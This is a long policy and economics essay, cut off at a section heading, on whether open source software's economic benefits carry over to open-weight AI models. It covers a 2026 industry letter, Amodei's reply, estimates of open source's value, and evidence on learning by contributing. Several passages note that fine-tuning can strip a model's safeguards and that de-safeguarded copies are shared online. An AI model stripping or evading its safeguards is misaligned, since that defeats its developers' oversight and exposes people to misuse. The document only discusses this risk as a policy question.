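# Whether the gains of open source software carry over to AI models that can be misused

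## The argument from open source software to open AI models

Open source software is software whose source code anyone may use, study, change and share under a public licence. Source code is the text that programmers write and computers carry out. The usual example is Linux, an operating system, which is the software that runs a machine and lets other programs work on it. Anyone can sell a product built on Linux without asking the people who wrote it. Few people deliberately use Linux, but nearly everyone who goes online depends on it. It runs over 96 percent of the world's top million servers and all of the top 500 supercomputers, according to *Model Panic*, a case for openness in AI from the R Street Institute, a think tank.

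Some companies release AI models in a similar way. A chatbot's model consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The chipmaker Nvidia introduced a small open-weight model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, in August 2026. A company can run a copy on its own machines, adapt it and build it into a product. According to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026), the company doesn't need to pay Nvidia or ask its permission.

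That headline uses "open-source" loosely, as much of the industry does. Strictly, an open source AI model is released with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to rebuild it. Open-weight models usually come without the data. Closed models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are available only through the developer's service or a licensed host's, where the company can monitor users and cut them off.

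Supporters of open-weight models expect them to repeat the economic success of open source software. Critics answer that some AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a model that finds software flaws is useful both to the team that repairs them and to criminals who want to exploit them.

### What openness removes

A gatekeeper is a person or body whose permission others need to use, inspect, change or distribute a technology. Openness removes the need for several of these permissions, and a developer can remove some and keep the rest, although people tend to talk about openness as a single property.

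Price is the most obvious barrier to access. Linux and downloadable model weights are free, although somebody has to buy the computing power to run a model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers may offer a public model to customers, so hosts undercut one another until the price approaches the cost of computing. A closed developer can also remove this barrier by giving its service away.

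On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department shut off access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both stayed offline worldwide for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute. No government can shut off a copy on a user's own disk. Critics of open models start from the same fact. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that a company that releases a model can no longer monitor its use, revoke access or change what it will do, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*.

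Open source software also lets people see how it works. A programmer who wants to know why Linux crashed can read the code. Someone who downloads a model gets billions of numbers, which they can measure and experiment on but cannot read as instructions.

Permission to change a model and permission to distribute it matter most in combination. Users change a model mainly by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. A clinic might fine-tune a model on its own records, while somebody else might use the same technique to remove its safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harm, such as trained refusals. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that if a developer trains a model not to hack, anyone with the weights can retrain it to hack. Only one person has to do this work, because that person can then distribute the changed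 model to others. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* reports that anyone can download copies of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with the safeguards already removed from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

### The letter of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) that the release alarmed investors and that officials in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. A crackdown would have had wide effects because most capable open-weight models, now including GLM-5.3, come from China, as Hedlin noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

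The industry answered on 24 July with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with 25 original signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Microsoft's repost of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), reports that it had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot.

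The signatories begin with the open source pioneers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open source software now supports most of the internet, they write, and the US military and federal research agencies rely on it. They add that it did more than make software cheaper, because it gave generations of engineers a common body of knowledge to build on. The United States, they continue, "now faces a similar choice with artificial intelligence". A great deal hangs on "similar". (Microsoft has come a long way here. In 2000 its chief executive said that Linux had "the characteristics of communism", as the Atlantic Council recalled in *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*.)

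The letter then describes the benefits. A startup or a university can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch, and can save the expensive frontier models for problems that need them. When many organisations can adapt and sell models, competition spreads to cloud services, chips and applications, and prices fall. A customer with its own copy keeps control of its data and need not worry about being tied to one supplier. The letter gives no figures for these benefits. According to the Atlantic Council, a separate letter of 22 July, from the startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies, cites a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models to power their products. This is decent evidence that startups want these models, but it doesn't show how much worse off they would be with a cheap closed one.

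The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks". Developers cannot control weights once they are released, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still reject prohibition, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable strength to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

The signatories also argue that closed models have risks of their own. Outsiders cannot see how a closed model fails, intruders can breach it, and relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. Open weights let a wide community look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories, who earlier cited the history of open source software for its economic benefits, now cite it as evidence that transparency can be safer than obscurity. They conclude that AI safety may depend on letting more people test the models.

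The signatories explain why defenders need open models, but they never compare what defenders gain with what attackers gain. The case against restriction depends on that comparison.

Their requests to policymakers are fairly modest. They want more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask lawmakers not to treat distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as theft in itself.

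### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei explained why in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July.

He agrees with much of the letter. He writes that open weights widen access to the AI economy, give customers more control, and that they strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Like the signatories, he prefers targeted legal and commercial remedies for distillation, but he is much more eager to see them applied.

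Amodei rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases. He gives an example from biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with materials that are easy to get, while defence would take years even if everything went well. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the delivery of Covid-19 vaccines, as the best case. He presents this as a worry about future models and wants tests before release to settle the question.

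The word "necessarily" makes his claim too easy to defend. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they could show that it usually improves safety without showing that it always does. But he is right that they don't compare attackers with defenders, and the example of Linux can't supply that comparison.

Amodei opposes a rule that US officials were reportedly considering against the use of Chinese open-weight models by American businesses. He argues that it would address neither of his main concerns. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. Such a government does not need to publish the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that it trains in secret. He worries next about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models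 that do not behave as their makers intended. He says open weights raise that risk because guardrails are hard to apply and nobody can monitor use or recall a release. But the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a rule that binds those businesses would mostly shield US AI companies from competition.

He proposes other measures. The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stop chip smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers get closer to the frontier than their chip supply would otherwise allow. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release.

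Astral Codex Ten complained that Amodei's post supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" when the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year, and that Amodei left readers to draw the obvious conclusion. The complaint is fair, because mandatory testing with a power to block release would not ban all open models but could have nearly the same effect as a ban on the strongest ones.

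The two camps have since moved a little closer on testing. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a statement to US lawmakers in December 2026 that both open and closed models should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". Huang still wants all Americans, not just "a handful of companies", to have the freedom to build with AI. Lobbying also continues. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and cited lower costs, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

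### Who stands to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, whoever makes the models. More people run models when they are free, and the closed developers, who are among Nvidia's big customers, are designing their own chips to depend on it less, as Forlini observed in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Amodei's proposal on chip exports would also reduce Nvidia's sales. Replit, another signatory, builds its coding service on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that price pressure from Chinese models would be welcome. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

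Anthropic has the opposite interest. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company told investors that "substantially all" of its revenue came from its own AI tools, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The same article cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. Open models also cost less. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many models, they processed 13 percent of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so it has a lot to lose. In October its head of international business, whose job includes selling Claude, said of open models that "by definition, there's more risk with them", as Bergen and Mackenzie reported in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*.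 In November Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI at Meta, accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and leave him in control, according to NDTV.

A statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. Amodei's opposition to a ban therefore deserves some weight, since a ban would have removed some of his cheapest competitors, and so does OpenAI's signature on the letter. But The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. If the report is right, their public positions are poor evidence of what they want. In any case, their motives can't settle whether the experience of open source software like Linux is a good guide to open models like Kimi.

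### The argument in four premises

The argument has four premises and concludes that open weights will bring large net gains and that governments should leave them available. The premises below start with the benefits and end with the harm.

1. Removing gates from software produced large economic gains. One much-quoted estimate values open source software at $8.8 trillion. The premise would look weaker if figures like that measured what it would cost to write the software again, and not what the world would have gone without.

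2. Identifiable mechanisms produced those gains. Firms reused the same code instead of each writing their own, programmers learned by reading it, strangers repaired it, and suppliers had to compete. Evidence that the zero price did nearly all the work would count against the argument, because a cheap closed service could then deliver most of the benefit with no release of weights at all.

3. Open-weight models have the same mechanisms. This fails if people learn little from having the weights, if one user's improvements seldom reach the others, or if only a few rich companies can afford to train the next version. Open weights might still be valuable for reasons of their own, but the history of software would no longer be evidence for it.

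4. The misuse that a release adds is small, or better defence makes up for it. What matters here is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it, for example with a closed model or an older open one. The R Street Institute doubts that restricting one model contains a capability at all, and suspects that it only decides who gets the capability easily. Cases in which attackers succeeded with an open model after failing without it would count against the premise, most of all where defenders had no quick answer. The offence-defence balance, whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more once it is widely held, need not be the same everywhere. A software company can sometimes send out a repair within days, and nobody can vaccinate a country that fast. So the premise could hold for hacking and fail for biology, and one set of weights may contain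 both abilities.

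## Estimating what open source software added to economies

The $8.8 trillion in the first premise comes from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School working paper that Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou published in early 2024. The paper covers the open source software that companies use, and also values it at $4.15 billion, about two thousand times less. The two figures measure different things, and neither measures how much richer open source has made anyone.

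### Where the $8.8 trillion comes from

Economists usually value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. *Public property as an economic factor* (Hoffmann et al., 2025) explains that this doesn't work for open source software, because it usually costs nothing and users can copy it without telling anyone. Hoffmann and his co-authors therefore needed stand-ins for both the price and the quantity.

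They set the price at what it would cost to write the software again. They counted the lines in each package (a reusable piece of code that programmers build into their own products), estimated how long it would take to write that many from scratch, and multiplied the time by wages from around the world. To estimate the time, they used COCOMO II, a standard formula in software engineering. *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle, 2019) gives an example in which the formula's default settings turn about 49,600 lines of code into 215 months of one programmer's time. At a typical US salary of $7,735 a month, that is $1.66 million, or roughly $34 a line.

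The $4.15 billion is the supply-side value, the total cost of writing every widely used package again, once, if the code vanished. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024), a blog summary of the paper, gives a range of $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion, depending on the assumptions. The Linux Foundation (2015) applied a cost model from the same family to its own projects alone, 115 million lines of code, and got more than $5 billion. That works out at over $120,000 for each year of work, so part of the difference probably comes from whose wages each estimate uses.

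To estimate how much open source software is used, the authors combined two datasets. Census II covers tens of thousands of firms and comes from companies that scan commercial software for third-party components, mainly to help clients comply with licences and find security problems. BuiltWith comes from scans of nearly nine million websites. Counting only software that firms demonstrably use improves on earlier work, because public code-hosting sites contain many projects that nobody runs.

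The authors then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of firms using it. If package *i* costs *cᵢ* to write and *nᵢ* firms use it, then:

supply-side value = Σ *cᵢ*

demand-side value = Σ *nᵢcᵢ*

The second sum is $8.8 trillion, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. It is about 2,100 times the first sum because it counts each dollar of programming once for every firm that uses the code. About 3,000 programmers account for 96 percent of the value. The authors think the total is probably too low, because no scan can find all the open source software in the world.

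Hoffmann adds that without open source, companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, explains how this ratio was calculated. The working paper puts companies' software spending in 2020 at $3.4 trillion. Adding the $8.8 trillion estimate gives $12.2 trillion, a little over 3.5 times what companies spent. The ratio is therefore the same estimate expressed another way, not a separate finding.

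### A package that costs $1 million to write

To see what the method counts, suppose a package costs $1 million to write and 1,000 firms use it. It is essential to 600 of them, each of which would spend $1 million rather than do without it. The other 400 use it for something minor, worth $20,000 to each.

Suppose an open source package costs $1 million to write and 1,000 firms use it for free. It adds $1 million to the supply-side value, which is the cost of writing it once. It adds $1 billion to the demand-side value, which is what the firms would spend if each had to write its own copy.

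Nobody would do that. Even if each firm could get the package only by writing its own, the 400 minor users would go without it and lose a combined $8 million in value. The other 600 would write it, at a total cost of $600 million.

Firms would more likely buy the software, as they usually do. A vendor can write the package once and sell a copy to everyone. Without competition, it might charge close to $1 million, above which its customers would write their own. Suppose the threat of a rival holds the price to $50,000. The 600 essential users pay $30 million in all, and the 400 others go without. At $2,000 everyone buys, and the vendor still takes in twice what it spent writing the package.

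| | Firms using it | Cost of writing it | Users' spending | Value of lost use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | 1,000 | $1 million | $0 | $0 |
| Every firm writes its own | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| Only firms that need it write their own | 600 | $600 million | $600 million | $8 million |
| A vendor charges $50,000 | 600 | $1 million | $30 million | $8 million |
| A vendor charges $2,000 | 1,000 | $1 million | $2 million | $0 |

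Customers' payments to a vendor are not a loss to the economy, because the vendor receives the money. Compared with the vendor that charges $50,000, open source makes the economy $8 million better off, because people who would not have paid that price can use the software. The firms that would have paid also keep $30 million, which matters a lot to them and to the vendor. Compared with the vendor that charges $2,000, open source gains the economy almost nothing. How much the economy gains from free software therefore depends heavily on what the paid alternative would have charged.

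The $8.8 trillion is best read as an upper limit on what the firms in the data would lose if the open source packages they use disappeared. A firm could rewrite any missing package, so, leaving aside delay and upkeep, it would lose at most the cost of doing so. The figure adds up that cost for every firm and package. It leaves out software that the scans missed and products that nobody would have started without free code, but for what it covers, the true loss would be smaller, and probably far smaller.

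Whitacre makes the same objection using curl, a free tool for moving data over the internet that tens of thousands of companies use. He asks whether, if curl had never existed, each company would have written its own version or one company would have written it and sold it to the rest. Whitacre ran a programme that funds open source at the software company Sentry, so he had no obvious wish to see the estimate shrink. An appendix to the working paper estimates the second case, in which the value of open source drops to $177 million and companies spend 1.00005 times what they spend now. The paper puts more weight on labour costs, on the grounds that this calculation needs too many assumptions for the data available, but Whitacre finds that unconvincing.

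He has picked the more realistic case, but $177 million can't be right either. If the packages cost $4.15 billion to write, vendors who collected $177 million would recover about 4 percent of their costs and would never write them. Hoffmann himself cites an earlier estimate, from US data, of $4.5 billion for just two open source programs, Apache and nginx, which send web pages to people's browsers. What companies would really pay lies somewhere between a few billion dollars and $8.8 trillion, and finding out where would take data on the prices of paid alternatives. (For AI models such prices exist, and The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* uses them to estimate possible savings of $20 billion to $48 billion a year.)

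*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, explains that vendors have an advantage over firms that build for themselves because vendors can spread the cost of development over many customers. It also points out that somebody still has to choose, adapt, check and maintain free code. Nagle (2016), in *Crowdsourced Digital Goods and Firm Productivity*, cites a review which found that the purchase price is less than 10 percent of the cost of using a piece of software. So even the first row of the table is too generous, since 1,000 firms would each pay staff to run the free package.

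The method values software at the cost of writing it. If coding agents cut that cost by nine tenths, the estimated value of open source would also fall by nine tenths, even though every program would be as useful as before.

### Why the figure is not a contribution to GDP

People often compare the $8.8 trillion with national income. The Taipei Times (2024) said it was more than double India's gross domestic product, and misprinted the $4.15 billion as trillions. SiliconANGLE's *Research shows open source fuels economic growth, AI innovation* (2025) rounded the figure up to $9 trillion, which it said open source "is shown to contribute". It also described the figure as including the profits of companies that use the software, but the calculation does not include profits.

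GDP is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. The $8.8 trillion is what it would cost to write, all at once, code that had built up over decades by the end of 2020. The people who would have written it were doing other jobs. Nobody produced or earned that $8.8 trillion in any year, so it can't be a share of any country's GDP.

GDP isn't a good measure of open source either. In *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Nagle compares open source with Wikipedia, which adds almost nothing to GDP directly and has probably reduced it, because people stopped paying for encyclopedias. Free software can raise GDP indirectly by helping firms produce more, but statisticians may credit the gain to something else. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2021), in *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation*, tracked the use of free server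 software over many years and found that updates to it distort analyses of why firms become more productive. The low value of open source in official statistics is therefore weak evidence that it adds little to the economy.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have replicated or revised the 2024 estimate, though people still use it. *Advancing Digital Government* (2025) cites the 3.5 ratio as evidence that governments can save money by sharing software. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites the estimate more carefully, only as a replacement value. An independent check would be useful because the Linux Foundation sponsored the original research, according to Whitacre, and Nagle has since become an adviser to the foundation.

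### Firms that use open source

Better evidence comes from comparing firms that use more open source software with firms that use less. *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity* (Nagle, 2019) does this with data on more than 1,500 US companies from 2000 to 2009. It starts from a standard model that explains a firm's value added (roughly, its sales minus what it buys from other firms) by its equipment, staff and spending on information technology, then adds the firm's use of free open source software as another input. The 2016 draft measured open source use by the number of free operating systems, such as Linux, that a firm ran.

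Such a comparison can mislead because well-run firms may adopt open source and also do well for other reasons. To address this, Nagle followed the same firms over time and used instrumental variables. An instrument affects a firm's productivity only by changing how much open source it uses, so any resulting change in productivity must come through the software.

He found that a 1 percent increase in the use of free open source software raised value added by 0.002 to 0.008 percent. He detected this gain only in firms with complementary capabilities, such as skilled IT staff and good infrastructure. In MIT Sloan Management Review, he wrote that companies in computing industries and heavy users of IT gained at once, while the rest saw no gain in the year of adoption and only small gains later. Smaller companies gained more than large ones. In his paper on government policy, he estimates that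 roughly a quarter of firms benefit.

The percentages are small partly because they describe the effect of only a 1 percent change in use. The average firm in the 2016 draft had value added of about $2.4 billion, so the effect comes to between $47,000 and $190,000 a year. This is consistent with an ITWeb report that Nagle put the gain at $100,000 in profit. If the relationship holds for larger changes, a firm that doubles its use would gain between 0.14 and 0.56 percent.

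This is the most careful of the studies, but it has problems. The draft put the effect of 1 percent more use at 0.093 percent, at least eleven times the published estimate, so the result depends heavily on the statistical method. The firms in the draft were large. Comparing firms also misses benefits that reach everybody, such as lower prices for customers. But the finding on complementary capabilities seems plausible, because a company with nobody who can run Linux gets little from being allowed to use it.

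### Countries that contribute to it

Free software might also help people start companies by reducing the money founders need. Wright, Nagle and Greenstein looked for this effect across countries in *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* (2023). The version in Wright's doctoral dissertation covers 207 countries from 2000 to 2016. The researchers counted each country's commits, the batches of changes that programmers submit to projects, on GitHub, the main site for open source projects. They took the number of new technology companies from Crunchbase, a business database. They then tested whether a country with more commits in one year had more new companies in the next, after allowing for population, income, internet use and workforce skills.

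A 1 percent rise in commits went with 0.2 to 0.4 percent more new IT companies. The average country in the data had 24 such companies a year, so a doubling of commits would go with perhaps four to eight more. (The dissertation gives 5 to 10 for a 1 percent rise, but that is closer to what its own estimates imply for a doubling.)

A country with a lively technology sector will have many programmers on GitHub and many startups, whether or not one leads to the other. To deal with this, the study again used instruments. Some pick out countries with skilled people in years of slow growth, on the theory that programmers with less paid work contribute more to open source. Others are based on national policies that favoured open source before 2010. With the instruments, the estimated effect nearly doubled, from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. This is odd, because if startups were also causing commits, correcting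 for that should have made the estimate smaller. The study suggests that errors in the data had hidden part of the effect.

The instruments may also be faulty. Slow growth affects startups directly by changing how many customers and investors they can find. Rich countries with skilled workers also tend to grow slowly, so the instruments may partly pick out rich countries, which have more startups anyway. The authors admit that none of their instruments is a "silver bullet". They also did not compare each country only with itself over time, because many of their measures barely change within a country. Lasting differences between countries, such as in the supply of venture capital, could therefore explain part of the result.

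According to the study, open source adds to a country's existing advantages and does not make up for the lack of them. In one set of estimates, the effect on IT startups is strong in the richer half of countries and indistinguishable from zero in the poorer half. In a shorter sample that ends in 2009, however, the effect looks similar in both halves. The results for workforce skill are more consistent, with a larger effect in countries with more skilled workers in every version of the estimates. Since every country could download the same code, the differences must come from what people could do with it, including what they learned by contributing.

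### France's procurement rule

In September 2012 the French prime minister, aiming to save money, told government departments to consider open source whenever they bought software or made major revisions to it. Nagle's paper on government policy treats this instruction, Circulaire 5608, as something close to an experiment, because it suddenly raised demand for open source in one country.

He collected 62 million commits made by GitHub users in 22 European countries between 2009 and 2016, and compared the change in France after the rule with the change elsewhere. French programmers made about 50,000 more commits a month than expected from the comparison, or nearly 600,000 a year. Assuming one line of code per commit, which is conservative, paying for that work would have cost almost $20 million a year.

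GitHub was growing everywhere at the time, and a large country adds more commits than a small one, so France might have pulled ahead of the average even without the rule. To check this, Nagle built a "synthetic France", a weighted mix of other countries that averaged 20,659 commits a month before the rule, against 20,656 for the real France. After the rule, the real France had more commits in most months. He also ran the comparison for Italy, which had passed a very similar law a month earlier and then ignored it, and found no detectable rise in commits. Only France followed such a rule, so he can't exclude some other change specific to France, but the case that the rule increased contributions is fairly strong.

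The evidence that the rule had wider benefits is much weaker. Nagle estimates that it led to 9 to 18 percent more IT startups a year (23 to 42 companies) and 6.6 to 14 percent more people in IT jobs. The jobs estimate implies that 883 new contributors a year led to between 42,000 and 90,000 jobs, or 48 to 102 jobs each. Nagle says this may seem very high, but that GitHub captures only some of the new contributors. Even if GitHub missed nine out of ten, each would account for 5 to 10 jobs. French IT employment was more likely growing for other reasons.

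Nagle reports that 0.6 to 5.4 percent more French firms used open source each year because of the rule, but he inferred this from the rise in contributions. When he compared France with other countries directly, he found no detectable effect on firms' use, and the estimate was slightly negative. He did not measure whether the government saved money, which was the purpose of the rule.

### Open source and European GDP

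The largest causal claim comes from *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware* (Blind, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), a report for the European Commission that related GitHub commits and contributors in EU member states to GDP, productivity, employment and startups. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021), companies in the EU invested about €1 billion in open source software in 2018, which brought the European economy between €65 billion and €95 billion. The study also predicts that 10 percent more contributions would add 0.4 to 0.6 percent to GDP each year and produce more than 600 additional technology startups.

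In the abstract, the European Commission's researchers estimate that benefits exceed costs by a little over four to one. That is much lower than the first pair of numbers would suggest if read as a return on investment, which would be at least €65 back for every euro.

The prediction about GDP is even harder to believe. If €1 billion paid for a year's contributions, 10 percent more would cost about €100 million. The EU's GDP in 2018, with Britain still a member, was roughly €16 trillion, so a gain of 0.4 to 0.6 percent would be worth €64 billion to €96 billion. That is more than €600 for every euro spent, and people would have noticed returns that large. The range is also almost the same as the one for the total impact in 2018, which suggests that both come from the same regression. More likely, GDP and the number of programmers on GitHub both grew in countries whose economies were becoming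 more digital.

The startup prediction isn't independent evidence either, because it is based at least partly on an earlier version of the study by Wright, Nagle and Greenstein. The Commission published the report with a notice that it does not guarantee the accuracy of the data.

### The size of the gain

Economists are still working out how to measure what open source software adds to economies. *Measuring the Invisible* (2026), a thesis on the German Sovereign Tech Agency's public funding of open source, calls the impact of such investment "an open and critical question". It proposes a more general version of the method Nagle used to construct a synthetic France.

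For now, Nagle's study of firms is the best basis for a rough figure. Suppose that firms with the right capabilities produce a quarter of the output of a $20 trillion economy, about the size of the United States in the late 2010s. If they all doubled their use of free operating systems, his estimates imply a gain of $7 billion to $28 billion a year. That covers only one kind of software and one doubling, so the total for all open source could be several times larger. Gains of tens of billions of dollars a year are therefore plausible. Gains in the hundreds of billions are possible, but that figure depends on results like the European Commission's, and none of the evidence here supports a figure in the trillions.

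The first premise therefore holds, but the gains were much smaller than the $8.8 trillion figure suggests and depended on existing skills. The firms that gained already had skilled people, and the countries that gained probably did too.

None of these studies subtracts the harm from misuse. A productivity study may pick up the lower output of a company that loses money to hackers, but none of the estimates includes a figure for what free code was worth to attackers or how much their victims lost. Blind and colleagues have a short section on whether open source software has a "dark side", but the Commission announced its estimate of €65 billion to €95 billion without deducting anything for it.

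## Finding out how open source made developers more capable

The companies that gained from open source software already employed skilled people. Some of those people may have learned their skills from open source, as the signatories of Nvidia's letter believe. If they are right, part of the gain came from what programmers learned, and free software with hidden code would not have produced that part.

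Programmers might learn by reading working code, or from experienced developers who review their changes. Openness can also benefit people without teaching them much. Employers can judge a programmer's ability from public work, and a company that contributes to shared code can steer it towards its own needs. People who dislike a project's direction can copy the code and develop it separately. These mechanisms rely on different permissions, so it matters which of them produced the gains.

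### Reading and review

*Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) explains that most commercial vendors supply only the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which programmers find hard to interpret. Open source software comes with its source code, but it is hard to know how much people learn from reading it, because GitHub's public records show who changed a file but not who read it.

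The best sign that people read open source code closely is that they improved it. In the 1970s Bell Laboratories gave other institutions the Unix operating system free or for a nominal charge, and many of them improved it and shared their changes. In the early 1990s the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois gave away the code of its web server. Brian Behlendorf, a 21-year-old who ran the server behind *Wired* magazine's website, wrote fixes for it and posted them to mailing lists, as other users did. They must have understood the code to do this. But they were already good programmers, and we can't tell from these histories how much reading the code improved their skills.

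Code review leaves more of a record. Reviewers in open source projects write two or three comments per proposed change on average and give newcomers more attention, according to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021). Most of the problems that programmers fix as a result make the code harder to maintain. A beginner can't find these problems by running the program, because it works. *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (2025) reports that experienced members often suggest specific edits to teach newcomers.

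In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), a survey of engineers who write software for scientists, 78 percent called mentoring during review important or very important. One engineer had noticed that students who went through a long review wrote better code afterwards. This is believable, but the survey recorded participants' opinions and didn't measure how much anyone improved.

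### Companies that contribute to Linux

Nagle (2018), in *Learning by Contributing*, looked for evidence of learning in companies' results. He asked why a company would pay its staff to improve software that its competitors use for free. His answer is that the staff get feedback from more experienced users on what they submit, and so learn to run the software better at their own company.

To test this, he looked up some of the companies from his productivity study in the Linux Foundation's records of contributions to Linux. He compared contributors with similar companies that only used open source, and followed companies over time. The contributors got up to 100 percent more value from the open source software they used.

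The comparison is useful because it rules out price and permission as explanations for the difference between the two groups. Both got Linux for free, and both could read, change and copy it.

The number is uncertain, though. "Up to" marks the top of a range, and the 2016 conference version of Nagle's *Learning By Contributing* put the gain at 11 percent. Companies also choose whether to contribute. One that plans to build its business on Linux will hire Linux experts, who will submit code and run Linux well even if they learn nothing from the reviewers. Matching accounts only for differences recorded in the data, and following a company over time removes only differences that stay fixed, so neither method accounts for a new plan to rely on Linux.

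Nagle reported in MIT Sloan Management Review that the benefit came mainly from writing code and much less from approving code that others had written. This favours learning over steering as the source of the benefit, because if companies had gained mostly by controlling the direction of Linux, employees with the power to approve changes should have been the most valuable. Nagle's explanation is that approvers tend to be senior people with less left to learn. The finding doesn't rule out steering, since a company can also steer by writing the feature it wants.

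### Startups that contribute

Nagle later reached a different answer with other data. He, Wright and Greenstein matched the GitHub accounts of software startups around the world to PitchBook, a database of companies that have raised venture capital. Startups that contributed more to open source grew more. The researchers attribute this to influence over the direction of the code, the impression that contributions make on investors and possible buyers, and contact with clients. They did not find that cheaper production or learning about new software developments explained the growth.

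Influence over the code can be worth a lot to a small company. Suppose a startup sells a tool that warns customers when their open source database is about to fail. If the startup's engineers persuade the database's maintainers to make it report memory use in a form the tool can read, every user of the database becomes a possible customer.

The results conflict less than they seem to. Nagle's 2018 study covered large organisations, as Changelog's *Learn by contributing* notes, and measured how productively they used software. A startup's growth depends much more on whether investors and customers have heard of it. Learning also refers to different things in the two studies. An engineer can learn to run Linux well without learning about new developments in software. That skill would raise productivity at a bank with thousands of servers but do little for a startup with ten. Contributing could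 therefore help large organisations by teaching their engineers, and help startups by making them better known.

Startups may learn from open source too. *Beefing IT Up for Your Investor?* (Conti, Peukert and Roche, 2025) linked 160,065 US startups to their GitHub activity and compared similar firms with and without it. Startups became substantially more likely to raise money after they engaged with open source communities. The link was weaker for those that used GitHub only for internal work, and startups with novel technology tended to gain more. The researchers think one important reason is that the communities gave startups outside knowledge that helped them build a first product, which is much closer to learning than to advertising.

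Roche (2021), describing earlier results from the same data, reported that startups became more active on GitHub in the year before their first funding round and less active in the year after. The timing fits two explanations: the startups may have been trying to impress investors, or they may have built a product, raised money and then turned to selling. They particularly increased work that drew on other people's technology, which is consistent with building a product.

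*Open Source Innovation by Software Startup Firms* found that US startups active in open source were more likely to be bought or to list on a stock exchange, and that the effect was larger for those that also held patents. Startups may therefore do best when they give away some of their technology and keep exclusive rights to the rest.

Steering also matters to big companies, which often release code themselves. *The Private Value of Open-Source Innovation* (Emery, Lim and Ye, 2024) estimated what these releases were worth to US companies from how their share prices moved in the three days after each one. It put the average project's value to the company at $842,849 and the total at nearly $25 billion. Companies that created more value this way later grew faster in sales, profits and staff. The average is far too small to see in Microsoft's share price, so the estimate depends heavily on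 the statistical model. It has some support, because higher-valued projects became more popular and randomly chosen dates gave much weaker results. The method can't separate the value of controlling a technology from the value of better recruitment or a better reputation.

### Showing skill to employers

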